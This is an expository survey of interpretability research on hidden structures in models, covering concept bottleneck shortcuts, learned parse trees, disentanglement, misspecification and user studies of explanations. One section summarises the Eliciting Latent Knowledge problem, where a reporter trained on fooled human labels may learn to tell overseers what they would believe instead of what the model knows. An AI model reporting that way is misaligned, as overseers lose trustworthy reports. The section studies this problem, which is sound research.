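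| Task | Training | Label score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, 16 of the 100 pairs | Labels only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| | Some concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| | Some concept labels and entropy penalty | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Arithmetic on a few pairs | Sums only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| | Products only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| | Sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving | Labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| | Concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

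Another system reached a label score of 99.3 on the 16 pairs with a concept score of 0.2, so it got almost every sum right from digits that were almost all wrong. No single remedy was reliable on that task for any of the three systems. The driving task uses real street scenes and 21 concepts, some of which are hard to recognise. Even a network trained on the concept labels alone scored only 60.3. Comparing the model's 39.4 with about 60 therefore gives a better measure of what it lost by learning without concept labels than comparing it with 100.

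The rules in these experiments were fixed and correct. In most concept models the predictor learns its own rule, which allows further shortcuts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. It trains on pairs in which both digits are even, both are odd, or only the first is odd. The model can reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, which is wrong.

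Bortolotti and colleagues allow the learned concepts to differ from the intended ones in order or name, because a user can learn the translation once and apply it everywhere. For example, a score meant to be high for "odd" and low for "even" may be reversed, as long as the predictor reverses it back. They prove that under certain conditions a model must learn the intended concepts and rule, up to a translation of this kind. In their experiments, however, the usual remedies often failed to meet these conditions, even in combination. Marconato and colleagues conclude in their overview that finding effective remedies that don't require significant annotation remains an open problem.

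### Parse trees learned from a task

Arithmetic and traffic rules have agreed concepts to compare with the learned ones, and sentences have agreed structures. Some language models infer a parse tree for each sentence, grouping its words into phrases. In "I saw the man with the telescope", grouping "the man" with "with the telescope" means the man had the telescope, while grouping "saw the man" first means the speaker used it. The models combine words in the order the tree sets. They learn the trees only from the error in a final task, without correct trees to train on.

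In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) tested two of these models, ST-Gumbel and RL-SPINN, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained each model five times and compared the trees from different runs with each other and with the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences parsed by hand. Agreement is again measured by F1 score, and accuracy is for the best run.

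| Source of the trees | Accuracy on the task (%) | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel, learned from the task | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.0 |
| RL-SPINN, learned from the task | 67.3 | 92.7 | 13.2 |
| A comparable model trained on conventional parses | 68.1 | 73.2 | 54.3 |
| Random | 68.0 | 32.6 | 21.3 |

ST-Gumbel was the most accurate model in the table, although its trees matched the Treebank no better than random ones. It grouped words into phrases such as "we briefly" and "discussed the". Anyone who read the trees as grammar would wrongly conclude from the first phrase that "briefly" modifies "we".

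Agreement between runs is not enough to show that a structure is meaningful. RL-SPINN's trees were consistent across runs because the model almost always joined the first two words, then added the third, the fourth and so on, regardless of the sentence.

The results with random trees help explain why training did not produce grammar. A model given random trees was right 68.0% of the time, and the same model given conventional parses was right 68.2% of the time. Because correct grammar barely improved accuracy on this task, training to reduce the final error did little to push the models toward it. ST-Gumbel's trees may have helped because they were shallow, so each word passed through fewer steps on the way to the classifier. Williams and colleagues suggest that this may make learning easier. They also found one partly sensible pattern in the trees, which joined "not" to the next word.

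### Learning a structure without any labels

Other researchers hoped that a network could find meaningful variables from the inputs alone, without even a final task. They wanted the variables to be disentangled, so that each corresponds to one factor in the data, such as the size or brightness of an object. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that a network cannot learn such variables from the inputs alone without further assumptions about the model and the data.

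The simplest case has two independent factors, size z₁ and brightness z₂, each with a standard normal distribution. Define two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

Like size and brightness, u₁ and u₂ are independent and standard normal. A model that uses u₁ and u₂ can recover the size and brightness from them and draw exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies. But changing u₁ alone changes both the size and the brightness. Because the pictures from the two models are identically distributed, no number of pictures is enough to determine which model has the meaningful variables. The theorem extends this to any set of independent continuous factors, whether or not they are normally distributed.

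The theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real data may have a structure that the right assumptions can exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting values. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. According to a longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

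*Natural latents*, a mathematical post on the AI Alignment Forum, studies the conditions under which two learners that make the same predictions with different latent variables must have one learner's variables be a function of the other's. Under those conditions, a person and a model that make equally good predictions could translate between their concepts.

### When every version of the model is wrong

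In all these cases one of the possible solutions was correct, so the model could have learned the right meaning. A misspecified model has no correct solution, but Steinhardt argues in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* that it can still predict well while its latent variables are badly wrong.

He begins with a straight line fitted to a curve. If the curve is y = x² and the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and accounts for 94% of the variation in y. If the data lie evenly between 2 and 3, the best line has a slope of 5 and accounts for more than 99%. Both lines predict well within the range of their data. But the slope, read as "the" effect of x on y, depends on where the data lie, and more data from the same range would not remove that dependence.

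A latent variable called "the shopper's preference" can still misrepresent what the shopper values, as an example from Steinhardt shows. A model predicts which drink a shopper buys (y) from information such as the price (x) by inferring how much the shopper values each drink (z). People want cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. If the shop ran a promotion in the warm weeks, the model may infer that promotions make people value cold drinks. Its predictions will look good until the shop repeats the promotion in winter. The model's estimates of what shoppers value might also become less certain, or the model might infer that shoppers value all drinks more equally than they do, so that chance can explain their choices.

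In the economics paper *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) describe misspecification as "the norm rather than exception". They point out that when a misspecified model has more conditions than it needs to fix its unknowns, different fitting methods estimate different quantities. Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) found that misspecification adds bias when models infer missing labels from unlabelled data. They offer a correction that removes this bias in certain cases.

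One reader objects to Steinhardt that a more capable learner would notice the curve and stop fitting a line. That would solve the problem with the line, but a learner that considers more kinds of model can also fit the same data in more ways, so it may again have to choose among several meanings. Another reader blames data that are plentiful but too uniform. Steinhardt's proposal, which fits both points, is to call a latent variable good if it leads to good predictions in many different situations, including ones created by intervening. He admits that it is less clear how to train a model for this, because most of those situations are never observed.

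The Cornell model of imagined people is misspecified because none of its six poses is lying down. It has to explain a bedside lamp by a person sitting or standing nearby, though it may still put the lamp in the right place.

### What would make an imagined person correct

A "red light" score is wrong if there is no red light. It is less obvious what would make an imagined person wrong, since everyone agrees that the room is empty. The drawing could make at least three different claims:

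| Claim | The figure is correct if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody was here | A person has used the place in roughly this pose | Record the room over several weeks |
| Somebody could be here | A person could take this pose and reach the objects | Ask people to try it |
| The room was arranged for somebody | Whoever placed the objects did so to suit a person in this pose | Ask for the room to suit a different person, and see which objects move |

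The claim about the past is too strict for the Cornell experiments. The rooms in the arrangement tests were computer models, so nobody had ever sat in them, yet the imagined people still improved the predictions.

If an inferred figure means only that a person could be there, it gives little reason to call the object in front of it a keyboard. A person could stand on almost any free patch of floor, and the model already rules out physically impossible figures.

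Jiang's hypothesis about monitors and keyboards depends on the claim about how the room was arranged. Steinhardt's test is useful here because it varies the situation. Suppose volunteers arrange a set of shelves for an adult and then for a child whose shoulders are 40 centimetres lower. If the model substitutes the smaller body and keeps the learned heights relative to it, it will predict that the objects should be about 40 centimetres lower. A model that measures positions from a fixed point on the wall will predict no change. If the volunteers do move the objects down, the figure represents something real about the arrangement. If they leave the objects where they were, the figure is only a convenient way to store distances between objects, and "because someone would stand here" doesn't explain their positions.

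The Cornell tests cannot show which of the three claims holds, because a figure can bring the predictions closer to the volunteers' choices under any of them. A user who sees the figure will probably not know which claim is intended, so the designer should state it. "People usually sit here" needs different evidence from "this desk seems set up for someone sitting here."

### When the labels come from people who can be fooled

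Concept labels are the most direct way to fix a meaning, but they record what the labelers believed. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider the case where the labelers cannot see the truth. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It includes a model that predicts what a camera will show after a planned series of actions. Some plans might let a thief take the diamond and put a false picture in front of the camera. The predicted video would still show a diamond, but to predict it the model would have to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

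The designers want to know what the model represents, so they train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the model's internal state. They can label only cases where people are sure of the answer. Two kinds of reporter would fit these labels equally well. The direct translator converts the model's internal state into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

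| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, and people can tell | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, and people can tell | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, but the video hides it | No | Yes |

Training includes only the first two rows, so both reporters have the same training error. It leaves out the case where they differ, which matters most. As in the digit problem, two meanings fit the same data, here "what is true" and "what a person would believe". If the people who label the data make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

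One reply is that the direct translator may be easier to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but want an argument that training cannot produce the human simulator, which might be easier to learn if the predictor represents the world very differently from people. They also consider the objection that their example is too tidy, because it treats both the model and the person as probabilistic networks with clear-cut variables. They answer that a messier model would probably make an honest reporter harder to train, and that a good method should at least work in the tidy case.

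Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss another proposal, which is to change the training objective to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video and the actions. Their counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. It randomly picks one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and answers as if that one were real. Its answers vary with the internal state but still don't report what the state represents.

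*Two challenges for ELK* raises a different problem, that of distinguishing a model's beliefs from its other representations. For example, a predictor might represent both where the diamond is and where the guards think it is, because the guards' behaviour affects what the camera will show. A reporter that translated the guards' belief would accurately describe something inside the model but still give the wrong answer about the diamond.

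## Which parts of the structure are worth showing

Even a faithful, correctly named hidden structure can contain much more than a user can check. A model might need five imagined people for a living room. With 15 joints each, that makes 75 joint positions, plus five locations, five orientations and a list of who uses which object. A user who wants to know whether the flat object on the desk is a keyboard needs only a small part of this.

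### Usefulness depends on the task

A part of the structure is useful if seeing it helps a person do a particular task better. In the room example, each task calls for something different:

| Task | What the user wants to know | What to show |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a label | Is this really a keyboard? | The person who would use that object, with the chair and monitor |
| Correcting a label | What can I change to get the right label? | Parts that the user can move and that affect the label, such as the person's location |
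| Debugging the model | Does it make this mistake elsewhere? | Figures from many rooms, grouped by mistake |
| Learning about the domain | How do people use these objects? | The learned relation between each type of object and a body |

A developer would learn little from one figure sitting on a computer case, but fifty such figures would point to a fault in the model. An office designer may need only the general pattern, such as the distance people usually keep from a television.

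### A rule for choosing what to show

For a user who is checking one prediction, a simple rule is to show the part with the highest value of

(chance that it is wrong) × (chance that correcting it changes the answer) / (time to check it)

The rule is an illustration with invented numbers, not a tested method. Here it compares two parts of the seated figure:

| Part | Chance it is wrong | Chance that correcting it changes the answer | Time to check | Value per second |
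|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the person | 0.2 | 1 | 2 s | 0.10 |
| Angle of the elbow | 0.5 | 0.01 | 5 s | 0.001 |

The value of showing a part is the expected number of changed answers per second of checking. The elbow is more likely to be wrong, but showing the location is worth 100 times as much. A display that highlighted the most uncertain part would direct the user to the elbow instead of the location.

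The rule's most important assumption is that the user can spot the error. If people notice a wrong location nine times out of ten, the value of checking it drops to 0.09. If they cannot tell whether a part is right, checking it is worthless whatever the other numbers are.

The rule assumes that a changed answer is a better one, but Verghese and colleagues found that correcting one concept can make a prediction worse. It also values each part separately. Suppose the person's location and the object's height are both wrong, and each is enough on its own to produce the label "keyboard". Correcting only one doesn't change the label, so the rule gives each a value of zero, even though correcting both would change it.

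Choosing which parts to show requires estimating how likely each part is to be wrong and how likely a correction is to change the answer. The first estimate usually comes from the model's own confidence, which is a good guide only if locations with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The second depends on how much the model uses the part. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) rates concept models by whether each concept has its own group of internal features and whether most of the evidence for the concept lies in that group. Models with higher ratings gained more from correct interventions and lost more from incorrect ones. If a model's answer doesn't depend on its concepts, even a badly wrong concept may not be worth checking.

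### Choosing which concept to ask an expert about

Correcting concepts can make a model more accurate, as Koh and colleagues found, but an expert may have time for only a few. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the program choose the questions. After each answer, it recomputes a score for every remaining concept and asks about the one with the highest:

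score = α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted concept, which is highest when the model gives "present" and "absent" equal probability. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the predicted label, and cost is the price of an answer. The researchers rescale the measures and choose the weights α, β and γ that work best on a separate set of examples.

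Because this score is a sum, a very uncertain concept can rank first with almost no influence. Suppose an elbow angle has a 0.5 chance of being wrong, which gives an entropy of 1 bit, and an influence of 0.01. A location has a 0.2 chance of being wrong, which gives 0.72 bits, and an influence of 1. Ignoring cost, the location scores higher with equal weights, by 1.72 to 1.01. If uncertainty counts four times as much as influence, the elbow angle scores higher, by 4.01 to 3.89. Multiplying uncertainty by influence would prevent this, although choosing the weights on real examples should also rule out most bad combinations.

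The measure of influence can be zero even when learning whether a concept is present would change the prediction. Suppose a concept is equally likely to be present or absent, and the label's current probability is 0.7. Learning that the concept is present would raise the probability to 0.9, and learning that it is absent would lower it to 0.5. Chauhan and colleagues average these two results before measuring the change, and because the average is 0.7, the influence is zero.

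One of the rules that Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared avoids the problem. It measures how far each answer would move the prediction before taking the average:

s = (1 − ĉ) · D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ · D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ)

Here ĉ is the predicted probability of the concept, ŷ is the current prediction, and ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the predictions with the concept set to absent and present. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, so opposite changes cannot cancel. In the example, s is about 0.10 instead of zero.

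Even simple rules save a lot of work. On the CUB bird photographs, Shin and colleagues had to correct 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve the error, but only 12 when they started with the most uncertain. The people who annotated CUB took about 0.7 seconds per concept, so this saves roughly 22 seconds per bird. The expected-change rule adds little computing time, since the 226 runs of the predictor it needs for 112 concepts take less than a hundredth of a second. But it tended to start with concepts that took people longer to annotate, which is a reason for the rule to include annotation time, as Chauhan and colleagues do.

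In tests on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays, choosing concepts by a combined score of uncertainty and influence worked better than asking about the same concepts in the same order for every image. On the birds, the combined score also worked better than uncertainty or influence alone. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper's summary gives 5–10% for five questions and its results section gives 20–25%. For the chest X-rays, the researchers consulted medical experts and set a labelling cost of 1 for very easy concepts, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. Using these costs to choose the questions gave better results for the same total cost.

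The best rule depends on the data. On photographs of skin conditions, the expected-change rule did best, but its advantage over random choice was smaller than on the birds. Correcting all 22 skin concepts still left an error of about 29%, because the concept list lacks information that better-chosen questions cannot supply.

In both papers, the "expert" was a program that looked up the answers in the dataset, and this matters most for the kinds of questions the rules tend to select. In one of Chauhan and colleagues' examples, the questions in a fixed order are about the bill and the wing colour, which are visible. Their program instead asks about the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which are closed. The model is uncertain because the photograph doesn't show these things, but a user who has only the photograph can't see them either. The simulated expert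 could answer because the dataset gives every bird the typical attributes of its species. The questions would suit a birdwatcher who had seen the bird fly, but the assumption that the user can spot the error fails for anyone else.

When annotators can't see a feature, a common practice is to enter "no". Shin and colleagues did this on birds for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, and the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A black tern with hidden wings, for example, was recorded as having no black wings. An interface that asks for corrections should therefore accept "I can't tell" and keep the model's value.

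An expert can also make the choice earlier, while building the model. The method in *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) offers the expert a small, varied set of candidate concepts. Once the expert picks one that makes sense, the method proposes others that work well with that concept. This may reduce the number of concepts that nobody can check, but the choice of which concepts to show for each prediction remains.

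### When more detail hides a mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence against showing users the whole structure and letting them choose which parts to use. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated apartment prices using a model that added a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight. For ordinary apartments, all the versions made the same predictions, so only the display could cause a difference.

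In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the amounts in the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box followed that model's. Following the model would have helped them, since it was more accurate than they were.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added $1.05 million to the prediction, which the researchers considered much too high. People who could see the amounts corrected the prediction less than people who could not (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

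Too much information seems to have been the problem. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the amounts corrected its mistakes better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the amounts almost disappeared among people who also read a note that the apartment had an unusual layout. People needed a reason to look at the faulty figure, even though it was already on the screen.

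These findings support showing less, but the evidence on mistakes comes mainly from the one invented apartment. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the amounts did not significantly change how far people departed from the prediction, although their price estimates were worse. The participants were also members of the public paid a flat fee, and an estate agent might have noticed the extra bathrooms immediately.

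### Whether the user can check the answer

A model can also show only its confidence, which takes only a moment to read. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared this with full explanations. They recruited 1,626 people and kept about 100 for each version of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

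On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model alone 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words that most influenced the model reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the reviews, highlights chosen by a human did no better than automatic ones.

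*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for such results, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose a program reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the program or solve the maze. If the program draws the path, the user can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall, which can be much faster than finding a path.

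This can make even a poor model useful. In one of their examples, an image has 1,000 possible labels and the model is right 10% of the time. Its explanations let users recognise every correct answer, and users solve the rest themselves. Someone who is 80% accurate alone then reaches

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

which is better than either the person or the model alone. Without a way to check, a model that is wrong nine times out of ten would be no help.

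Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier user studies by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people with the model did better than both people alone and the model alone:

| Result | Number | Did the explanation allow verification? |
|---|---|---|
| People with the model did not beat both | 21 | No |
| They did, but also without explanations | 3 | No |
| They did, with explanations | 5 | Yes |

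A match this perfect is a reason for some caution, because Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were public, and deciding whether an explanation "allows verification" takes judgment. At least one case is open to dispute. They count a trivia study among the five successes, but Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had listed it among studies in which the model would have done better alone.

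The argument's substantive claim is that most explanations don't help people check whether an answer is right. When a model highlights the words behind its judgment of a film review, the user learns what influenced the judgment but must still read the review to check it. The rest of the argument can sound almost true by definition, because an explanation that doesn't help people check answers can't help them pick out the wrong ones.

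Fok and Weld also discuss limits of their argument. Checking may work in only one direction, since a drawn path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution. An explanation can expose a gross error without verifying anything, as when a lung cancer detector highlights a mark outside the lung. But a model can be right for the wrong reason, so a user who rejects every prediction with a bad explanation will reject some correct ones. No explanation can confirm in advance a prediction that depends largely on chance, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld restrict their argument to individual decisions and suggest that explanations may be better suited to debugging, audits and discovering new knowledge.

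They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, because a correct path through a maze is a good reason to accept the answer however the program found it. That seems right for accepting or rejecting an answer, but correcting one by editing the structure requires faithfulness. If the label did not depend on the imagined person, moving that person will not change it. Debugging also needs a faithful structure, because a developer who repairs a reason the model never used will leave the fault in place.

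### A pose and a matter of taste

A user can check an imagined person against the room in a few seconds by seeing whether there is a seat under the body and whether the hands reach the object. When a robot proposes a place for a computer mouse, this comes close to checking the answer itself, because a good place is largely one that a seated person can reach.

The same check is much weaker when the robot labels an object, because a tray on the desk would fit the seated figure almost as well as a keyboard. A user standing in the room can also just look at the object, which is quicker than studying a figure. The pose is more helpful if the object is half hidden, but even then it mostly lets the user reject a label whose figure is physically impossible, such as one with its legs inside a cabinet.

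Other latent structures have nothing comparable to a chair. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, studied a film recommender that describes each person as a blend of five inferred types of viewer. The predicted rating is the average of the types' ratings, weighted by their share in the blend. If someone is 60% a type that would give a film 4.5 and 40% a type that would give it 4.0, the prediction is

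0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 4.0 = 4.3

The arithmetic is clear, and a language model gave the types names such as "The Thrill Seeker", but people cannot tell by introspection whether they are 60% one type.

The researchers asked 326 students and staff at a Belgian university to judge three recommendations each. One group got no explanation. The others read short texts that the language model had written from the viewer types, from films the person had liked, or from both. People rated the texts about films they had liked as more transparent than those based on the viewer types, even though the recommender computes its ratings from the types, not directly from those films. The differences were small or negligible. Texts that combined both sources got lower satisfaction ratings than texts based on either one alone, and some readers couldn't follow the connections.

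The preference for familiar films makes sense if people value what they can check. A reader knows whether she liked *Interstellar*, but she can hardly test a claim that a film offers "deeper reflections on human ambition". Yet remembering that she liked *Interstellar* doesn't tell her whether she will like the new film. Ease of checking is therefore a poor reason to show part of the structure unless that part also bears on the prediction.

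The study measured participants' impressions, not whether they chose better films. The researchers had also told the language model not to mention the weights of the viewer types, so no participant saw the factors themselves, and showing them directly might have worked better or worse.

### What a partial structure leaves out

A display can mislead by leaving things out, even if everything it shows is true. Suppose the model infers two people near the flat object. One sits at the desk and would type on it, which adds 2.0 to the log-odds of "keyboard". The other sits on the sofa and would use it as a tray, which subtracts 1.8. The total is 0.2, so the probability of "keyboard" is 0.55, only slightly better than even. A user who sees only the person at the desk and the 2.0 would calculate a probability of 0.88.

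Bansal and colleagues tested this kind of omission. One version of their display explained only the model's answer, and another also gave the best case for the runner-up. When the model was right, people shown the first version did better than those shown only the model's confidence. When it was wrong, they did worse on the beer reviews and the law questions but 5% better on the book reviews, perhaps because the model's mistakes there were so obvious that people learned to distrust it.

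A compromise was then tested that added the case for the runner-up only when the model's confidence was below a threshold, about 89% for the reviews. People became less likely to accept the model's answer when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Fok and Weld imagine a variation on the maze, with three exits and a program that says which is nearest. They expect that drawing only the path to that exit would not help, since the user would still have to measure the others, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. This suggests that an explanation for a room might need to show the best figure for "keyboard" next to the best figure for "tray". Showing both doubles what the user has to read, so it is worth doing mainly when the two labels are close. A safeguard that adds less reading is to print the weight of whatever the drawing omits.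 In the example, a note beside the figure at the desk would give its contribution as +2.0 and that of everything not shown as −1.8.

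## How a hidden structure is made readable

After designers choose which parts of a hidden structure to show, they have to choose how to show them. An imagined person could appear as a drawing, as the words "working at the desk" or as 45 coordinates, three for each of 15 joints. Legibility is how quickly and correctly a given user can read the display. Designers can measure it by asking people a question about the display, such as which object the imagined person is using, and recording their answers and response times.

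Legibility is separate from faithfulness and usefulness. A clear drawing doesn't show that the classifier used the person, and the 45 coordinates are hard to read even if the label depended entirely on them.

How readable a structure is also depends on the reader. Diving officials use codes such as 407C. *Action Quality Assessment via Hierarchical Pose-guided Multi-stage Contrastive Regression* (2025) explains that the 4 stands for an inward dive, the 7 for seven half somersaults and the C for the tuck position. A judge can read the code at a glance, but most spectators would need it explained.

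### One set of poses, four displays

Suppose the room model assigns probabilities to three poses for one imagined person: 0.40 to standing at the shelf, 0.35 to sitting upright at the desk and 0.25 to leaning forward at the desk.

| Display | What the user sees | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest skeleton | A figure standing at the shelf | Exact position and posture | Probabilities and alternatives |
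| Shaded skeletons | Three figures, darker if more probable | Positions, alternatives and a rough idea of the probabilities | Exact probabilities, and clarity where bodies overlap |
| Named activity | "Someone working at the desk" | The likeliest kind of use | Posture, probabilities and alternatives |
| Sentence | "Probably someone working at the desk (60%), possibly someone at the shelf (40%)" | Probabilities and alternatives | Posture and the exact position of the hands |

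The skeleton shows the most probable single pose, standing at the shelf, while the named activity places the person at the desk. Both summaries are accurate, because the two desk poses have a combined probability of 0.60 even though neither is the most probable pose. A user who saw only the skeleton would think the model placed the person away from the desk.

The shaded figures avoid this error but can cause another. Jiang's model can place several imagined people in one room, so a user might mistake three versions of one person for three people. The words "working at the desk" also describe an activity, which her later version does not represent. A designer could draw both desk poses and print the sentence underneath, though users would have more to read.

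### Drawing the structure over the input

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) uses a tissue map as the hidden structure. One network gives each point in a three-dimensional scan of the retina one of 15 labels for healthy tissue, signs of disease or flaws in the image. A second network receives only this map and recommends one of four referrals, from urgent to observation only.

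The first network was trained on 877 scans in which people had marked the tissues by hand, in about three of each scan's 128 slices. The second was trained on the maps of 14,884 scans with known diagnoses and referral decisions. Koh and colleagues later compared this sequential training with other schemes. The first network was trained only to copy the manual markings, so nothing in its training rewarded hiding a code for "urgent" in the map.

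On 997 new patients, the system recommended the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. The two best of eight experts were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases when they had only the scan. A network that went straight from scan to referral also had an error rate of 5.5%, so using the readable map did not reduce accuracy.

The map also helped the researchers locate a fault. On scans from another manufacturer's device, the error rate rose to 46.6% because the first network labeled unfamiliar-looking tissue as extra retinal layers. De Fauw and colleagues added 152 scans from the new device to the training data and retrained that network, leaving the second unchanged. The error rate then fell to 3.4% (4 of 116 patients).

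Clinicians can view the thickness of each tissue as a coloured layer over the scan. They can also switch between five maps, each produced by a separately trained version of the first network, and see the diagnosis probabilities for each map. The maps agree except where the scan is ambiguous. On the unfamiliar device they differed strongly, which would have warned a clinician that something was wrong.

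De Fauw and colleagues measured the system's accuracy, but not whether clinicians make better decisions when they see the map. They propose a randomised trial as a next step. They also note that a map with one label per point may leave out information needed for other diagnoses.

### From a skeleton to a scored report

A skeleton drawn over a video of a dive shows where the diver's limbs are, but not how good the dive was. Many programs learn to score a dive directly from the video. *FineDiving* (2022) argues that nobody can explain such a score by pointing to a particular step of the dive. It therefore introduces a collection of 3,000 dives with each step labeled, and a method that compares each dive in detail with a reference dive.

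*A Decade of Action Quality Assessment* (2025) describes two levels of feedback beyond a bare score. A program can list what a diver did well and badly and how severe each error was, then compute the score from that list. It can also use the list to suggest what to work on, such as straightening the legs in the pike position.

A skeleton makes this fault easy to measure. Suppose the hip is at (0, 0), the knee at (4, 0) and the ankle at (7, 3). The line from knee to hip is (−4, 0) and the line from knee to ankle is (3, 3), so the angle θ between them satisfies

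cos θ = (−4 · 3 + 0 · 3) / (4 · √18) ≈ −0.71

This gives an angle of 135°. A straight leg would be 180°, so the report can state "knee bent by 45°" and apply a deduction.

*FineCausal* (2025) describes an earlier system of this kind that uses neural networks to turn the video into readable symbols, uses rules to assess the quality, and produces a report in words and pictures. *FineCausal* itself models how visual features and stages of the action affect one another.

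If rules compute the score from the listed faults, the diver can work out how much straighter legs would have earned. The report is only a post-hoc explanation when a network computes the score and a language model adds the faults afterwards. Even a faithful report can be wrong. If the program misplaces the ankle in the spray, it will report a bent knee, and the stated angle of 45° will make the error look like a precise measurement.

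A vision-language model can also produce a score with no visible structure. One prompt in *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?* (2026) limits the answer to a single number from −5 to 5, with no explanation. These scores are easy to compare with the judges' marks, but they wouldn't help an athlete improve.

### Showing typical examples

The words "grey hair" are easy to read, but they don't tell a user what the model counts as grey hair. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, answer this with prototypes, typical pictures that the model uses to recognise concepts. The model divides an image into parts, compares each part with every prototype, and gives it the concepts of the prototypes it resembles:

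p(concept | part) = Σ_j p(prototype j | part) · p(concept | prototype j)

Suppose a part of a photograph matches one prototype with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and "grey hair" has a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The probability of "grey hair" is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The model rounds this to "yes" before predicting the label, to limit leakage.

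A user can look through a table that shows a picture of each prototype beside its concepts. The table is informative only if the pictures contain everything the model uses. The researchers therefore convert each prototype's internal code into a picture and back into a code, and the model uses only the second code. Halfway through training, they also replace each prototype with the most similar real image part so that the pictures look realistic.

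The model classified 63.4% of the CUB birds correctly, compared with 63.6% for a standard concept model. On photographs of celebrities, it predicted the concepts with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 81.3%.

The table also makes some errors easy to repair. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers put wrong concept labels into the training data. Some prototypes were then mislabelled, such as a 1 labelled as a 5. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

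More prototypes make the model more accurate but give the user more to inspect. In the bird experiment, the model treats the whole photograph as one part, so a picture of an entire bird beside "curved beak" doesn't show whether the model used the beak. This matters because the audit of CUB found models that recognised wing and tail concepts from the head.

Users may also want explanations based on examples they already know. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) introduces SimplEx, a post-hoc method that lets users choose the examples, so a doctor could see a prediction explained through her own patients. SimplEx approximates the model's internal representation of a new case by a weighted average of the representations of the chosen cases.

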